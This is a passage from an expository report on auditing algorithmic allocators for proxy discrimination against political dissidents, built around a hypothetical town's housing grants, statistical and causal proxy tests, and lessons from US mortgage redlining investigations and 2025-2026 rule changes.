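The judgment concerns criminal convictions, which require much stronger proof than a grant decision. Its reasoning is still useful to an auditor, because a feature can be much more common in one group than another without proving anything about a particular person.

### Past complaints

Complaints are harder to interpret than addresses, because the same record can have several meanings. In a hypothetical housing office's database, three households each have the entry "complaints: 3". The Parks reported the same leak three times because nobody came to mend it. The Rossis appealed against three small decisions because Mr Rossi used to be a solicitor and knows how to appeal. The Khans sent three letters as part of a tenants' campaign against the head of the office.

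The entry indicates the Parks' unmet need, the Rossis' willingness to use their rights, and the Khans' opposition. These meanings can overlap, since a campaigner may also have a leaking roof. Marking households down for complaining would hurt the Parks as well as the Khans. If every complaint were instead treated as a sign of need and households were marked up for it, people like the Rossis would be favoured over neighbours who never complain.

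An office has good reasons to keep complaints, such as finding unfinished repairs and bad contractors. It can make them less ambiguous by recording what each complaint was about, whether it was justified and whether anyone fixed the problem. The allocator can then use a justified complaint about a leak as evidence about the roof and ignore the total number of complaints. But the office should not sort complaints into sincere and political ones, because that would create the political field that the form leaves out.

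In the running example, suppose that 30 percent of dissident households and 5 percent of other households have complained in the past three years. Then 600 dissident households and 4,900 others have complained. Dissidents make up 10.9 percent of the households that complained and 1.5 percent of those that did not.

### Combinations

In the town, about one in ten households in District N is dissident, and so is about one in ten households that complained. If dissidents in District N are as likely to have complained as dissidents elsewhere, and the same holds for other households, then 300 dissident households and 450 others in the district have complained. Dissidents then make up 40 percent of the district's households that complained.

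Real features usually overlap, and a second one may add little. To estimate the party of voters who had not revealed one, Brown and Enos combined the 2016 vote in each voter's precinct with the voter's race, age, gender and turnout. When checked against a survey, their estimates had a Brier score of 0.23, which they interpret as about 77 percent accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the truth, so 0 is perfect, and assigning everyone a probability of 50 percent would score 0.25. The combination was therefore only slightly better than that for individuals. Averaged over whole counties, their party estimates for all voters did match past election results closely.

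Some features, such as a family's address and its children's school, reveal dissent only when combined. Imagine a different town with 20,000 families, half on each side of a river, and a school on each bank. Some parents protest the council's school policy by sending their children to the school across the river.

| | Families | Dissident families | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the east bank | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
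| Live on the west bank | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Use the east school | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Use the west school | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Live on one bank and use the school on the other | 500 | 200 | 40% |

An auditor who checked address and school separately would clear both, since the share of dissidents is 2 percent on each bank of the river and at each school. A model with both features could find the families who cross the river to get to school.

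A system with 50 features has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, too many to check by hand. An auditor can instead train a separate model to predict dissent from all the features at once, using people whose views are already public, such as those who signed a published petition. The auditor then tests the model on signatories and non-signatories whose records were not used in training. If it predicts much better than the best single feature, some combination of features reveals dissent. A failure to predict is weaker evidence that no combination does, because people who sign petitions may differ from dissidents who keep a lower profile.

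### A worksheet for each feature

For every suspected proxy, an auditor can record the share of dissidents among people with the feature and among people without it, the documented reason for using it, the date it entered the system and who can edit it. The two shares measure how strongly the feature reveals dissent. The other entries help the auditor judge whether the system has a legitimate reason to use it.

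The tax agency's experience shows why dates and editing rights matter. In July 2011, senior officials replaced the criteria based on names. In January 2012, a team of specialists changed the criteria again, without senior approval, to focus on policy positions. The responsible director found out three months later. The agency also had no list of the applications that staff had selected under 16 of the 17 criteria in the 2017 report, so TIGTA could not work out how many organisations the criteria had affected.

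Suppose the hypothetical town's records give these answers:

| | Address in District N | Complaint in the past three years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dissidents with the feature | 10% (1,000 of 10,000) | 10.9% (600 of 5,500) |
| Share of dissidents without it | 1.1% (1,000 of 90,000) | 1.5% (1,400 of 94,500) |
| Documented reason for use | Planning surveyors' routes | Following up unfinished repairs |
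| Date it entered the system | First year of the scheme | Third year of the scheme |
| Who can edit it | Grants manager | Any grant officer |

A household in District N is about nine times as likely to be dissident as one elsewhere, so the district belongs near the top of the list. The documented reason for using it is to plan visits, which would not justify using it to rank applications. If the ranking model receives the district code, the auditor should ask why. The complaint record also needs attention, because any officer could alter it after a household had criticised the office.

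The auditor should report the number of households along with the percentages. If only three households share a feature and two of them are dissident, the share is 67 percent, but that could easily be chance. A feature added to the system a month after a protest deserves a closer look, but the timing isn't proof, because the town may have planned the change long before.

A completed worksheet could help someone find dissidents, since it ranks the features that best identify them. The auditor should keep any list of known dissidents away from the allocator's owners and give those owners only the totals they need to answer questions about a feature.

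## Testing whether a model uses a proxy

The third step of an audit is to find out whether the allocator's decisions depend on the listed features. This requires an auditor who can read and run the model, has the applicants' data, and knows which applicants in at least a sample are dissidents, perhaps from a published petition. An auditor without access to the model has to submit test applications instead.

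### What "use" can mean

Weerts and colleagues require evidence of both proxy capacity and proxy use, but researchers disagree about what either term means. Tschantz surveyed the definitions, which rest on statistics, causes or intentions.

On the simplest statistical definition, a proxy is any feature that correlates with the protected trait. District N qualifies, but so does almost everything else about a household. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, whose result correlates with race. It would be odd to call the result a proxy for race when a model uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia. Datta and colleagues narrow the definition by requiring that the trait also predict the feature. In a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, the changing room a person uses is a proxy for sex under their definition, because each can be predicted from the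 other. A locker number is not a proxy, because it reveals its user's sex but can't be predicted from it.

Causal definitions concern what happens to a decision when the feature changes. An auditor can change only the district in a household's file, or also change whatever depends on the district, and the two tests can give different results. Suppose a model subtracts ten points for living in District N and adds ten for a long wait since the last survey, and households in District N have all waited a long time because surveyors neglect the district. Changing the district then affects the score if the auditor changes it alone, but not if the waiting time changes too.

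An intentional definition requires that someone chose the feature in order to reach the group. Evidence of that intent is more likely to be in correspondence than in code. Prince and Schwarcz's definition requires that the feature be useful because of its link to the trait, which is easier to test on a model. Tschantz describes a method that trains the model twice, with and without the trait, and compares how much weight the feature gets each time.

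Suppose the town's model predicts how many hours of staff time a household's complaints will take. Dissident households take ten hours on average and others take one. The average is 1.9 hours in District N and 1.1 elsewhere, so a model given only the district predicts 0.8 more hours for households in District N. If the auditor retrains it with a field for dissent, the 0.8 falls to zero, because the district predicted staff time only because more dissidents live there. If the extra time instead came from old pipes that made everyone in the district complain more, the 0.8 would remain. The method is less reliable when the trait and the feature predict the outcome equally well, since some learning algorithms then divide the weight between them arbitrarily.

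Tschantz doesn't endorse a single definition. He thinks the term "proxy discrimination" fits better as more of these relationships hold and as they get stronger. An auditor who reports proxy use should therefore state which definition the finding uses.

### Taking the model apart

Datta and colleagues combine a statistical test with a causal one and apply both to the parts of a model. Their algorithm first splits the program p into two pieces. The first, p₁, computes an intermediate result, such as the answer to "is the address in District N?". The second, p₂, uses that result and the applicant's other data to produce the decision. The algorithm repeats this for every expression in the program, so in a decision tree it examines each question and each branch.

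It then measures how strongly each component's result X is associated with the protected trait Z:

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The measure that combines these terms, called normalised mutual information, is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

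The causal test measures the component's influence on the decision:

ι(p₁, p₂) = E Pr[ p₂(**X**, p₁(**X**)) ≠ p₂(**X**, p₁(**X′**)) ]

Here **X** and **X′** are the full records of two people drawn at random, and E is the average over such pairs. The algorithm replaces the first person's result for the component with the second person's, keeps the rest of the first person's record unchanged, and checks whether the decision changes. Influence is the share of pairs for which the decision changes.

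The algorithm flags a component if its association is at least ε and its influence is at least δ, where the auditor chooses both thresholds. A person or panel then decides whether the use is acceptable. Datta and colleagues call this judge a "normative judgment oracle" and count the model as discriminating by proxy only if it rejects the use. If it does, a repair algorithm replaces part of the model with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy least while bringing the association or the influence down to its threshold.

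Datta and colleagues' method requires the program's code as well as its outputs. They prove that no definition based only on what a model computes, regardless of how it is written, can meet four reasonable requirements at once. Examining the code lets them catch a bank that hides its preference for white areas by offering loans to people who don't want them. But it means that two programs that make identical decisions can get different results from the test. The method assumes honest cooperation, and they acknowledge that a programmer could deliberately evade it.

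One test of the method used a loan model, a decision tree trained on American census data without the gender field. The first question in the tree was about relationship status, which reveals gender because its values include "husband" and "wife". The repair algorithm left this question in place but replaced a later question about education with a constant, which made the first question matter much less. A repaired model can therefore meet the thresholds and still contain the proxy.

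In their other examples, the associations were small even where the issue was serious. *Ricci v. DeStefano* was a lawsuit over promotion exams taken by 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. The full set of promotion rules had an association with race of only 0.044, and the separate rules for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. In a model trained on 125 Japanese credit applications, a question about joblessness had an association with gender of 0.020, compared with 0.005 for the model's decisions. A lender might justify that question because people without jobs may struggle to repay.

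The algorithm can miss a proxy made of many components that each have little influence. It also requires data on who has the protected trait, which an auditor of political discrimination often won't have.

### Weighted sums

Many allocators just add up points. For these linear models, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, developed a faster search that can also find proxies spread over many features. Suppose the score is

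Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ

where each X is a feature and each β its weight. A component is then any sum

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1.

A component can therefore include all of one term and half of another. Its association with the trait is their squared correlation, and its influence is its variance as a share of the score's variance:

Asc(P, Z) = Cov(P, Z)² / [Var(P) Var(Z)]

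Infl(P) = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

There are infinitely many components, so the search is an optimisation problem. The algorithm looks for the values of α that maximise Var(P) while keeping Asc(P, Z) at or above ε. It does this once for positive correlations with the trait and once for negative ones. If the most influential component from these searches has influence below δ, the model contains no proxy at those thresholds.

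The exact problem is hard to solve reliably, and the solver sometimes stopped early in the experiments. Yeom and colleagues therefore give an approximate version that replaces the component's standard deviation with the sum of its terms' standard deviations. That sum is never smaller, so the approximation can produce false positives but not false negatives.

They also allow for business necessity by letting the user exempt one feature, X₁. A proxy is exempt if it stops being a proxy once X₁ is taken out and its association with the trait is not much stronger than that of X₁ alone. The second condition prevents a combination of features from being exempted because it includes X₁ when it reveals much more about the trait than X₁ does.

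Yeom and colleagues tested the method on two law-enforcement datasets. Chicago's police used the Strategic Subject List to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. The researchers had no access to the police model, so they trained a linear model to imitate it, using data on 290,085 people. Their model explained about 80 percent of the variation in the scores. They found only weak proxies for race. Some components with an association of at least 0.02 had an influence of about 0.23, but none with an association of at least 0.05 had an influence as high as 0.01. When they exempted gang membership, no remaining proxy had an association of 0.033 or more. That result is reassuring only if the police recorded gang membership fairly.

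The other dataset described 1,994 American communities. The researchers removed the variables that directly measured race and those with missing data, then trained a model on the remaining 90 to predict violent crime. One component, which combined 58 variables, had an association with race of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. The strongest single variable had an association of 0.73. Exempting any one variable made little difference, because others could take its place. An auditor who finds a similar pattern in a housing office's model can't fix it by deleting the worst feature.

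### Large neural networks

These early methods suit models whose parts a person can read. A large neural network spreads what it has learned over millions or billions of numbers, and no single number means "lives in District N". Datta and colleagues expected such networks to need new techniques. Work from 2025 and 2026 offers some, though they are better at measuring whether a model can use a proxy than whether it does.

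The standard way to measure capacity is probing. A network turns a text into a list of numbers, called its representation. An auditor leaves the network unchanged and trains a small classifier to predict the protected trait from that list. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) applies this to clinical text, using equal numbers from five recorded categories of race, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. If a probe does much better than that, the representation contains information about race. Failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because a more powerful probe might find it.

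A probe can succeed even if the network's decisions don't depend on the information it detects. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about insurers that feed ready-made representations into their own models. Deleting the whole representation wouldn't show whether the decisions depend on that information, because it would remove many other attributes too.

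To test whether a model uses a trait, an auditor needs to change that trait and nothing else. Weerts and colleagues explain that this is hard with images because a map of the pixels that most affect a decision may highlight a face but can't show whether skin colour or something else about the face was responsible. Text is easier when the clue is a single word or phrase. For example, an auditor could replace "tenants' campaign" with "choir" in a letter about a leaking roof and see whether the score changes. A critic's writing style is much harder to swap.

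An auditor can also intervene inside the network. The auditor finds the average difference between dissidents' representations and other people's, subtracts it, reruns the model and counts the changed decisions. Subtracting a random vector of the same size gives a baseline. This method resembles the influence measure of Datta and colleagues. Because the difference may also carry information about age or district, a change in decisions suggests that the model uses a proxy for dissidence but does not prove it.

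*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses feature attributions, which estimate how much each feature raised or lowered a score. It proposes that a model treats groups equally if these attributions are statistically unrelated to the protected trait. This test could reveal a penalty on dissidents even if a bonus elsewhere in the model cancels it out. Like the older methods, the test requires data on who has the trait.

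### Why District N looks harmless

In the hypothetical town, let X be whether a household lives in District N and Z whether it is dissident. From the earlier table, H(X|Z) is 0.4537 bits, H(Z|X) is 0.1262 and H(X, Z) is 0.5952. The association is therefore

1 − (0.4537 + 0.1262) / 0.5952 = 0.026

To calculate the influence, suppose that one household in five would get a different decision if its district alone changed. Two households drawn at random live in different areas 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the influence is 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.036.

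The district accounts for all of the 8.2-percentage-point approval gap between dissidents and others, yet both numbers look negligible. Yeom and colleagues advise against thresholds much above 0.05 for their own measures, and an auditor who applied 0.05 to these two numbers would not flag the district as a proxy. The auditor would also miss it using their squared correlation, which is only 0.036 here.

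Averaging over the whole town is a problem for both measures, because 98 percent of households aren't dissident and 90 percent live outside the district. In a hypothetical second town, half of all households are dissident. As in the first town, 50 percent of dissidents and 9.2 percent of others live in the penalised district, and the penalty is 20 points.

| | Dissidents are 2% of households | Dissidents are 50% of households |
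|---|---|---|
| Association | 0.026 | 0.090 |
| Influence | 0.036 | 0.083 |
| Approval gap | 8.2 points | 8.2 points |

An auditor with thresholds of 0.05 would flag the district in the second town and clear it in the first, though dissidents face the same disadvantage in both. This follows from a formula Yeom and colleagues give for a trait that people either have or lack: a score's association with the trait equals the squared gap between the groups' average scores, multiplied by Var(Z) / Var(Ŷ). Var(Z) is 0.25 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.0196 for a group of 2 percent. If the gap and the spread of scores are the same, the association is about thirteen times smaller for the small group.

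Because of this effect, the normalised mutual information between an allocator's decisions and dissent can be low even when it refuses every dissident household. If it refused all 2,000 dissident households and 20,000 others, the value would be only 0.052.

Averages can also hide a strong link that holds for only some values of a feature. In the census data, Weerts and colleagues found that the mutual information between relationship status and sex was just 0.271. But 19,715 of the 19,716 people listed as husbands were male, and 2,328 of the 2,331 listed as wives were female. The other categories, such as "unmarried", were mixed, which lowered the average.

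### What to report instead

Lowering the thresholds until District N is flagged would also flag many harmless features. A better way to measure capacity for a rare group comes from Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, who works for the lender Upstart. He looks for the value or range of a feature where the group is most concentrated, and measures the strength of that evidence with a Bayes factor:

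B = P(feature | dissident) / P(feature | not dissident)

For District N, B is 0.500 / 0.092, or 5.4. It would be the same in the town where half of the households are dissident. A record of complaints has a B of 6, and the combination of living in District N and having a record of complaints has a B of about 33.

Sharma uses B to set a different threshold for each group. If π is the group's base rate, he flags a feature when the group's share among people with some value of it reaches

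T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B set at 5, the threshold is 83 percent for a group that makes up half the population and 9.3 percent for a group of 2 percent. Dissidents make up 10 percent of District N, so the test flags it. A 95 percent threshold for every group would be much less even, because it would require a B of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for a group of 3 percent.

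Sharma lets the organisation that runs the model choose B, so a biased allocator can easily clear itself. An outside auditor should choose B before seeing the results. The test can also miss a feature that dissidents lack. If an allocator favoured a district of 10,000 households where no dissidents lived, B for the rest of the town would be only 1.1.

Sharma's test checks whether a feature can act as a proxy, so the auditor still has to show how the feature affects decisions. The simplest way is to report the 20-point penalty for living in District N and the share of each group that faces it. By these figures, 10 percent of dissident households lose a grant because of the penalty, compared with 1.8 percent of others.

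The rarity of dissidents doesn't shrink these figures, and a panel can judge them more easily than it can judge an entropy ratio. Any threshold the auditor sets should apply to the difference between the last two percentages.

Access to the model also makes a small sample more useful. Suppose the auditor has a random sample of 200 dissident households. Comparing their approval rate with everyone else's would give a gap of about 8.2 points, with a margin of error of 6.4 points. An auditor who can run the model can measure the 20-point penalty directly and needs the sample only to estimate what share of dissidents live in the district, which reduces the margin to about 1.4 points. Neither margin would account for the bias introduced by using a list of petitioners instead of a random sample.

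### Causal definitions

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) prove in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* that statistics on the trait, features, outcomes and predictions can't in general show whether the trait affects a prediction in an objectionable way, because different causes can produce the same data. They start instead from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, which the auditor has to draw from knowledge of how the system works.

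The auditor then labels some of the variables. A *resolving variable* is one that the trait influences in a way the auditor accepts. In a well-known case at Berkeley, women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments, and someone who accepts that explanation would treat the choice of department as resolving. A proxy, for Kilbertus and colleagues, is a variable that the trait influences and that the auditor thinks should not affect the decision. A predictor R is free of proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy P,

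P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The "do" means someone sets the proxy to that value, rather than observing it. Anything that depends on the proxy then changes too.

Deleting a proxy from a model removes its effect only if the proxy doesn't affect any of the model's other features. Suppose surveyors inspect District N so hastily that they record 10 points less damage on each roof than they would elsewhere, and the allocator ranks households by recorded damage. Deleting the district code would leave the 10-point penalty in place. To remove the penalty, the allocator has to keep the code and use it to add 10 points for each household in the district.

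The requirement that the trait influence the proxy can exclude some proxies for dissent. A letter criticising the housing office results from dissent, but an address may come first, for instance if years of broken heating turned an estate's residents into critics. The address would then not count as a proxy, though it reveals dissent just as well. Tschantz raises a similar doubt with an example from Walmart, in which an employer could use willingness to gather shopping carts as a proxy for low future healthcare costs, although neither causes the other and both result from good health. For an audit concerned with harm to dissidents, it makes more sense to test causally whether the proxy affects decisions and statistically whether it is linked to dissent.

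### Is there a principled line?

The concept of a proxy may seem arbitrary if it depends partly on what the auditor labels as one. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that no formal property turns a variable into a proxy for race. It notes that American courts have treated location and ancestry as proxies, but not certain hairstyles heavily associated with race. It concludes that the choice is political, and objects that programmers now make it with little oversight. A related difficulty is that a criterion can be both relevant to a decision and a reliable proxy, a point that *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) takes from Barocas and Selbst.

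The researchers who build these tests largely accept that they involve such judgments. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, calls the deliberate labelling of variables central to the causal approach, and Datta and colleagues leave the decision to their oracle. Writing the judgment down lets other people dispute it and see what an audit left out. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) replaces the causal graph with logical rules about the world and proves that there are no proxies if the rules never mention the protected trait, so an auditor who wrote down nothing about dissent would clear any allocator.

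According to Weerts and colleagues, British courts apply a clear test, treating a criterion as inseparable from a protected trait only if everyone it disadvantages has the trait. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people above the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men, so everyone who lost out was a man. District N would easily fail this test because nine-tenths of its households are not dissident, so the test would allow an 8.2-point gap.

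The allocator's published rules are a more useful basis for deciding which inputs it may use. If the rules define need by roof condition, the allocator may use roof condition even if dissidents happen to have better roofs, but its owners have to justify using the district. The rules don't settle every case, because a district code might help predict storm damage that nobody has inspected, though a wind zone might do that just as well.

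The allocator's owners should not make the remaining judgments, since they are the people dissidents criticise. An independent panel could make them instead and publish its reasons for each feature it allows.

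## What redlining investigations teach

The fourth step of an audit is to measure what people receive. Investigators in the United States have done this for decades to detect redlining by mortgage lenders. Lenders seldom explained their decisions to outsiders, so much of the evidence came from records of who applied, where they lived and whether they got a loan.

### The maps and the mortgage insurer

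Two federal agencies changed American mortgage lending in the 1930s. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) bought mortgages from banks and offered the borrowers easier terms. By 1936 it had bought a tenth of all non-farm mortgages, according to *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. HOLC also drew maps that graded city neighbourhoods by credit risk and marked the riskiest in red. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured banks against losses on mortgages, so lending was much riskier in neighbourhoods it wouldn't insure. Its underwriting manual treated the arrival of "inharmonious racial groups" as a threat to property values.

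The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) drew the maps that popular accounts often blame for redlining. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022) argue in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* that these maps had little effect on where HOLC lent or where the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured mortgages. HOLC lent widely in poor neighbourhoods and to Black homeowners, but the FHA didn't insure mortgages in the low-income areas where the vast majority of urban Black Americans lived. The FHA had excluded these areas from the start, using block-by-block data from the census and relief programmes, and where it insured mortgages changed little after HOLC drew its maps.

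Other economists think the maps did lasting damage. In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021) compared neighbourhoods on either side of the maps' borders. They found that a worse grade led to lower home ownership, lower house values and more segregation in later decades. The borders often followed existing differences, but they tried to correct for this. The research that NBER summarises found that Black households lived mostly in distressed areas years before the maps were drawn, and that the maps locked in segregation rather than creating it. Both sides could be right if the maps influenced private lenders but not the two agencies.

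An auditor who finds a housing office map with District N coloured red should check when it was drawn. If approvals in the district were already low before then, the cause is probably an older rule or habit.

### Public loan records

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to report their mortgage lending. Since 1990 the public data have covered individual applications, including the applicant's race, sex and income, the property's census tract and the lender's decision. The Boston Fed (2020), a regional arm of the US central bank, reports that these records showed lenders refusing Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants.

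Lenders replied that the records left out credit histories, debts and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The Boston Fed accepted that the data alone could not prove or disprove discrimination. But the records showed a large difference that lenders had to explain, and anyone could check it.

### The Boston study

Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992), economists at the Boston Fed, collected the missing information for *Mortgage Lending in Boston*. They asked Boston-area lenders for 38 further details about mortgage applications made in 1990. They included every application from Black and Hispanic people but only a random sample from white people, because a random sample of all applications would have included too few minority applicants. The final sample had about 3,000 applications. An auditor could oversample dissidents, who are even rarer, in the same way.

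The researchers then estimated how the chance of refusal depended on factors including debt, credit history, employment, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, the type of property and the neighbourhood. Minority applicants had weaker finances on average, and this explained much of the difference in refusal rates. Before the adjustment for these factors, lenders refused minority applicants at 2.7 times the rate for white applicants. After it, the ratio was about 1.6. Lenders would have refused 17 percent of minority applicants with the same recorded characteristics as white applicants, compared with 11 percent of the white applicants.

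In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996) also found that race played an important, though much smaller, role once they included the extra information. They compared applicants within the same neighbourhood, so they were testing whether lenders treated people differently by race rather than whether lenders avoided certain places. In the hypothetical town, the same comparison would remove the 8.2-point gap, because dissidents do no worse than their neighbours.

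Critics argued that the study omitted relevant variables, used the wrong model and contained errors in the data. Browne's *Mortgage Lending in Boston? A Response to the Critics* reports that race still affected the chance of getting a mortgage after the analysis took account of concerns raised by some of the strongest critics. Browne was defending her own study, but the Boston Fed had released data from it, so other economists could run their own analyses.

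Critics also pointed to default rates. If lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard, the minority borrowers they accepted might be expected to default less often. Tootell, who co-wrote the study, writes that the economist Gary Becker and the journalists Brimelow and Spencer argued in 1993 that default rates could explain the refusals.

But average default rates can't settle this. Suppose a bank accepts white applicants with up to a 10 percent risk of default, but Black applicants only if their risk is below 5 percent. Most of the white borrowers might be very safe, with an average risk of 2 percent, while most of the Black borrowers are close to their limit, with an average of 4 percent. The Black borrowers would then default twice as often even though the bank was stricter with them. A fair test would compare the riskiest borrowers the bank accepted from each group, but they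 are much harder to identify.

### People who never apply

Refusal data miss people whom a lender discourages from applying. In a redlining examination, regulators therefore look at where applications come from as well as how the lender decides them. They define the area the lender could reasonably serve and mark the neighbourhoods where most residents belong to minority groups. They then map the lender's applications, loans and branches, and check where it advertises and its loan officers work. Some investigators also send paired testers, who pose as similar customers of different races.

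The examiners next calculate what share of the lender's applications comes from the marked neighbourhoods, and compare it with the share for similar lenders in the same market, often those with between half and twice as many applications. A low share could mean that few people in those neighbourhoods want or can afford a mortgage, but this is less plausible if similar lenders receive many applications there.

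The US Department of Justice combined this evidence in a recent redlining lawsuit against City National Bank over its lending in Los Angeles County. The bank agreed in January 2023 to pay more than $31 million to settle. The department alleged that, from 2017 to at least 2020, other lenders received more than six times as many applications each year as City National did from neighbourhoods where most residents were Black or Hispanic. Only one of the 11 branches the bank had opened or acquired over 20 years was in such a neighbourhood, and the bank had assigned no employee there to seek mortgage applications. The bank disputed the allegations, and because it settled, no court ruled on them.

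Discouraging people from applying can make a lender's refusal rate look better. The town's allocator approves 6,000 of the 10,000 applications from District N, or 60 percent. Suppose clerks had talked 2,000 of the households it refused out of applying. The allocator would then have approved 6,000 of 8,000, or 75 percent. District N's shortfall compared with the rest of the town would have fallen from 20 points to 5, although no more roofs would have been mended. Mrs Wang, whose residents' committee in Qingdao told her not to apply for Dibao, would also be missing from any table of refusals.

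Peer comparisons fail, however, when every lender avoids a neighbourhood, because none of them falls behind the others. Lenders also object that a bank may have ordinary business reasons for where it opens branches. Some of these objections appear in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending. One industry commenter asked the bureau to state that lagging behind peers is not enough, on its own, to prove intentional discrimination, but the bureau left that question to the courts.

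### US rules after the changes of 2025 and 2026

Unequal results now carry less legal weight in the United States. Under the theory of *disparate impact*, a policy can be unlawful because it harms one group disproportionately, even unintentionally. The National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026) describes a three-step test that HUD, the federal housing department, adopted in 2013. The challenger first had to prove a discriminatory effect. The defendant then had to prove that the practice was necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose. If the defendant succeeded, the challenger could still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose.

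In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB applied this policy to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in a final rule published in April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable. Under the rule, the act does not prohibit neutral practices because of their effects alone. A neutral criterion is still illegal if someone designed or applied it as a proxy to favour or harm a protected group.

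The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants to spoken or written words and images, so a lender's choice of where to open branches or advertise no longer counts as discouragement. This weakens the legal basis for the kind of examination described above. A commenter told the CFPB that dozens of court-approved redlining settlements had relied partly on the old definition. The CFPB and two other agencies have also removed disparate impact from their examinations, according to ABA Banking Journal's *HUD proposes to remove disparate impact from Fair Housing Act rule* (2026).

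The changes in housing are less complete. In January, HUD (2026) proposed withdrawing its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act and leaving the matter to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) issued a supplementary proposal to do the same with its rules for recipients of federal housing money, following a final rule the Department of Justice issued for its own funding in December 2025. The August proposal was open for public comment until early October 2026.

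Agencies can't overturn court rulings or state laws by changing their regulations. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and that decision still stands. National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court recently let a disparate-impact suit involving a credit union proceed. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, according to NFHA (2026), a fair housing organisation that welcomed their statement.

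The CFPB based its decision mainly on the wording of the act, which doesn't mention effects. It also worried that lenders might consider race when designing policies, to avoid unequal results. Opponents argued that intent is hard to prove, especially when a lender uses an automated model. Of the three origins of harm described earlier, the new credit rule would still cover a proxy that an official planted deliberately. It would probably not cover one that a model copied from old decisions or found while minimising costs, unless someone intended the result.

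Political opinion isn't a protected characteristic under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the act forbids lenders to penalise people for exercising their rights under federal consumer credit law in good faith. Someone who disputes a debt therefore has some protection against a lender that gives lower scores to people who complain. The international covenant discussed at the start of this report gives dissidents broader protection.

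### How to apply the methods to an allocator

The first thing to ask for is *decision-level data*, with one row for each application. The town could publish the year, district, recorded roof condition, decision, amount and waiting time. It should include pending and withdrawn applications, because the tax agency's treatment of conservative groups consisted mostly of delay. Mortgage records give a census tract instead of an address, and the town should be at least as careful, since neighbours might recognise a household from a few details. An auditor can examine more sensitive fields in private.

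The auditor should then count everyone who is eligible, including those who never applied. Suppose a housing survey finds 15,000 eligible households in District N and 99,000 elsewhere. If dissident households in each area are as likely to apply as other households there, the results are as follows.

| | Dissident households | Other households | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,000 | 98,000 | |
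| Eligible | 2,600 | 111,400 | |
| Received a grant | 1,400 | 76,600 | |
| Grants as a share of applicants | 70.0% | 78.2% | 8.2 points |
| Grants as a share of eligible households | 53.8% | 68.8% | 14.9 points |

The gap nearly doubles because fewer eligible households apply in District N, where dissidents are more common. This doesn't prove that anyone discouraged them, since they may not have heard about the grant or may have assumed the office would refuse. The auditor should interview some of the households that didn't apply and check where the town advertised the scheme.

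A similar system elsewhere can serve as a benchmark. Suppose a neighbouring town has the same rules and a district with equally old houses, where approvals are 4 points lower than in the rest of that town. District N's shortfall is 20 points, so the age of its houses is unlikely to explain all of it. The benchmark is useful only if the other town's allocator is reasonably fair. If it also penalises complaints, the two systems could look alike because they share that fault.

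The auditor should also expect a dispute about which legitimate factors the comparison left out. Before releasing any results, the auditor can ask the allocator's owners to list every factor their published rules allow and to supply the data. If they later object that something is missing, the auditor can calculate how important it would have to be to explain the disparity, which gives critics something specific to look for. In the Boston study, the remaining gap was about 6 percentage points. A missing factor that raised the chance of refusal by 20 points could explain the whole gap only if it were 30 points more common among minority applicants than among otherwise similar white ones (0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06).

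### How dissent differs from race

Mortgage investigators can use records of each applicant's race and census data on each neighbourhood. But no census counts dissidents, and many of them have good reason to hide their views.

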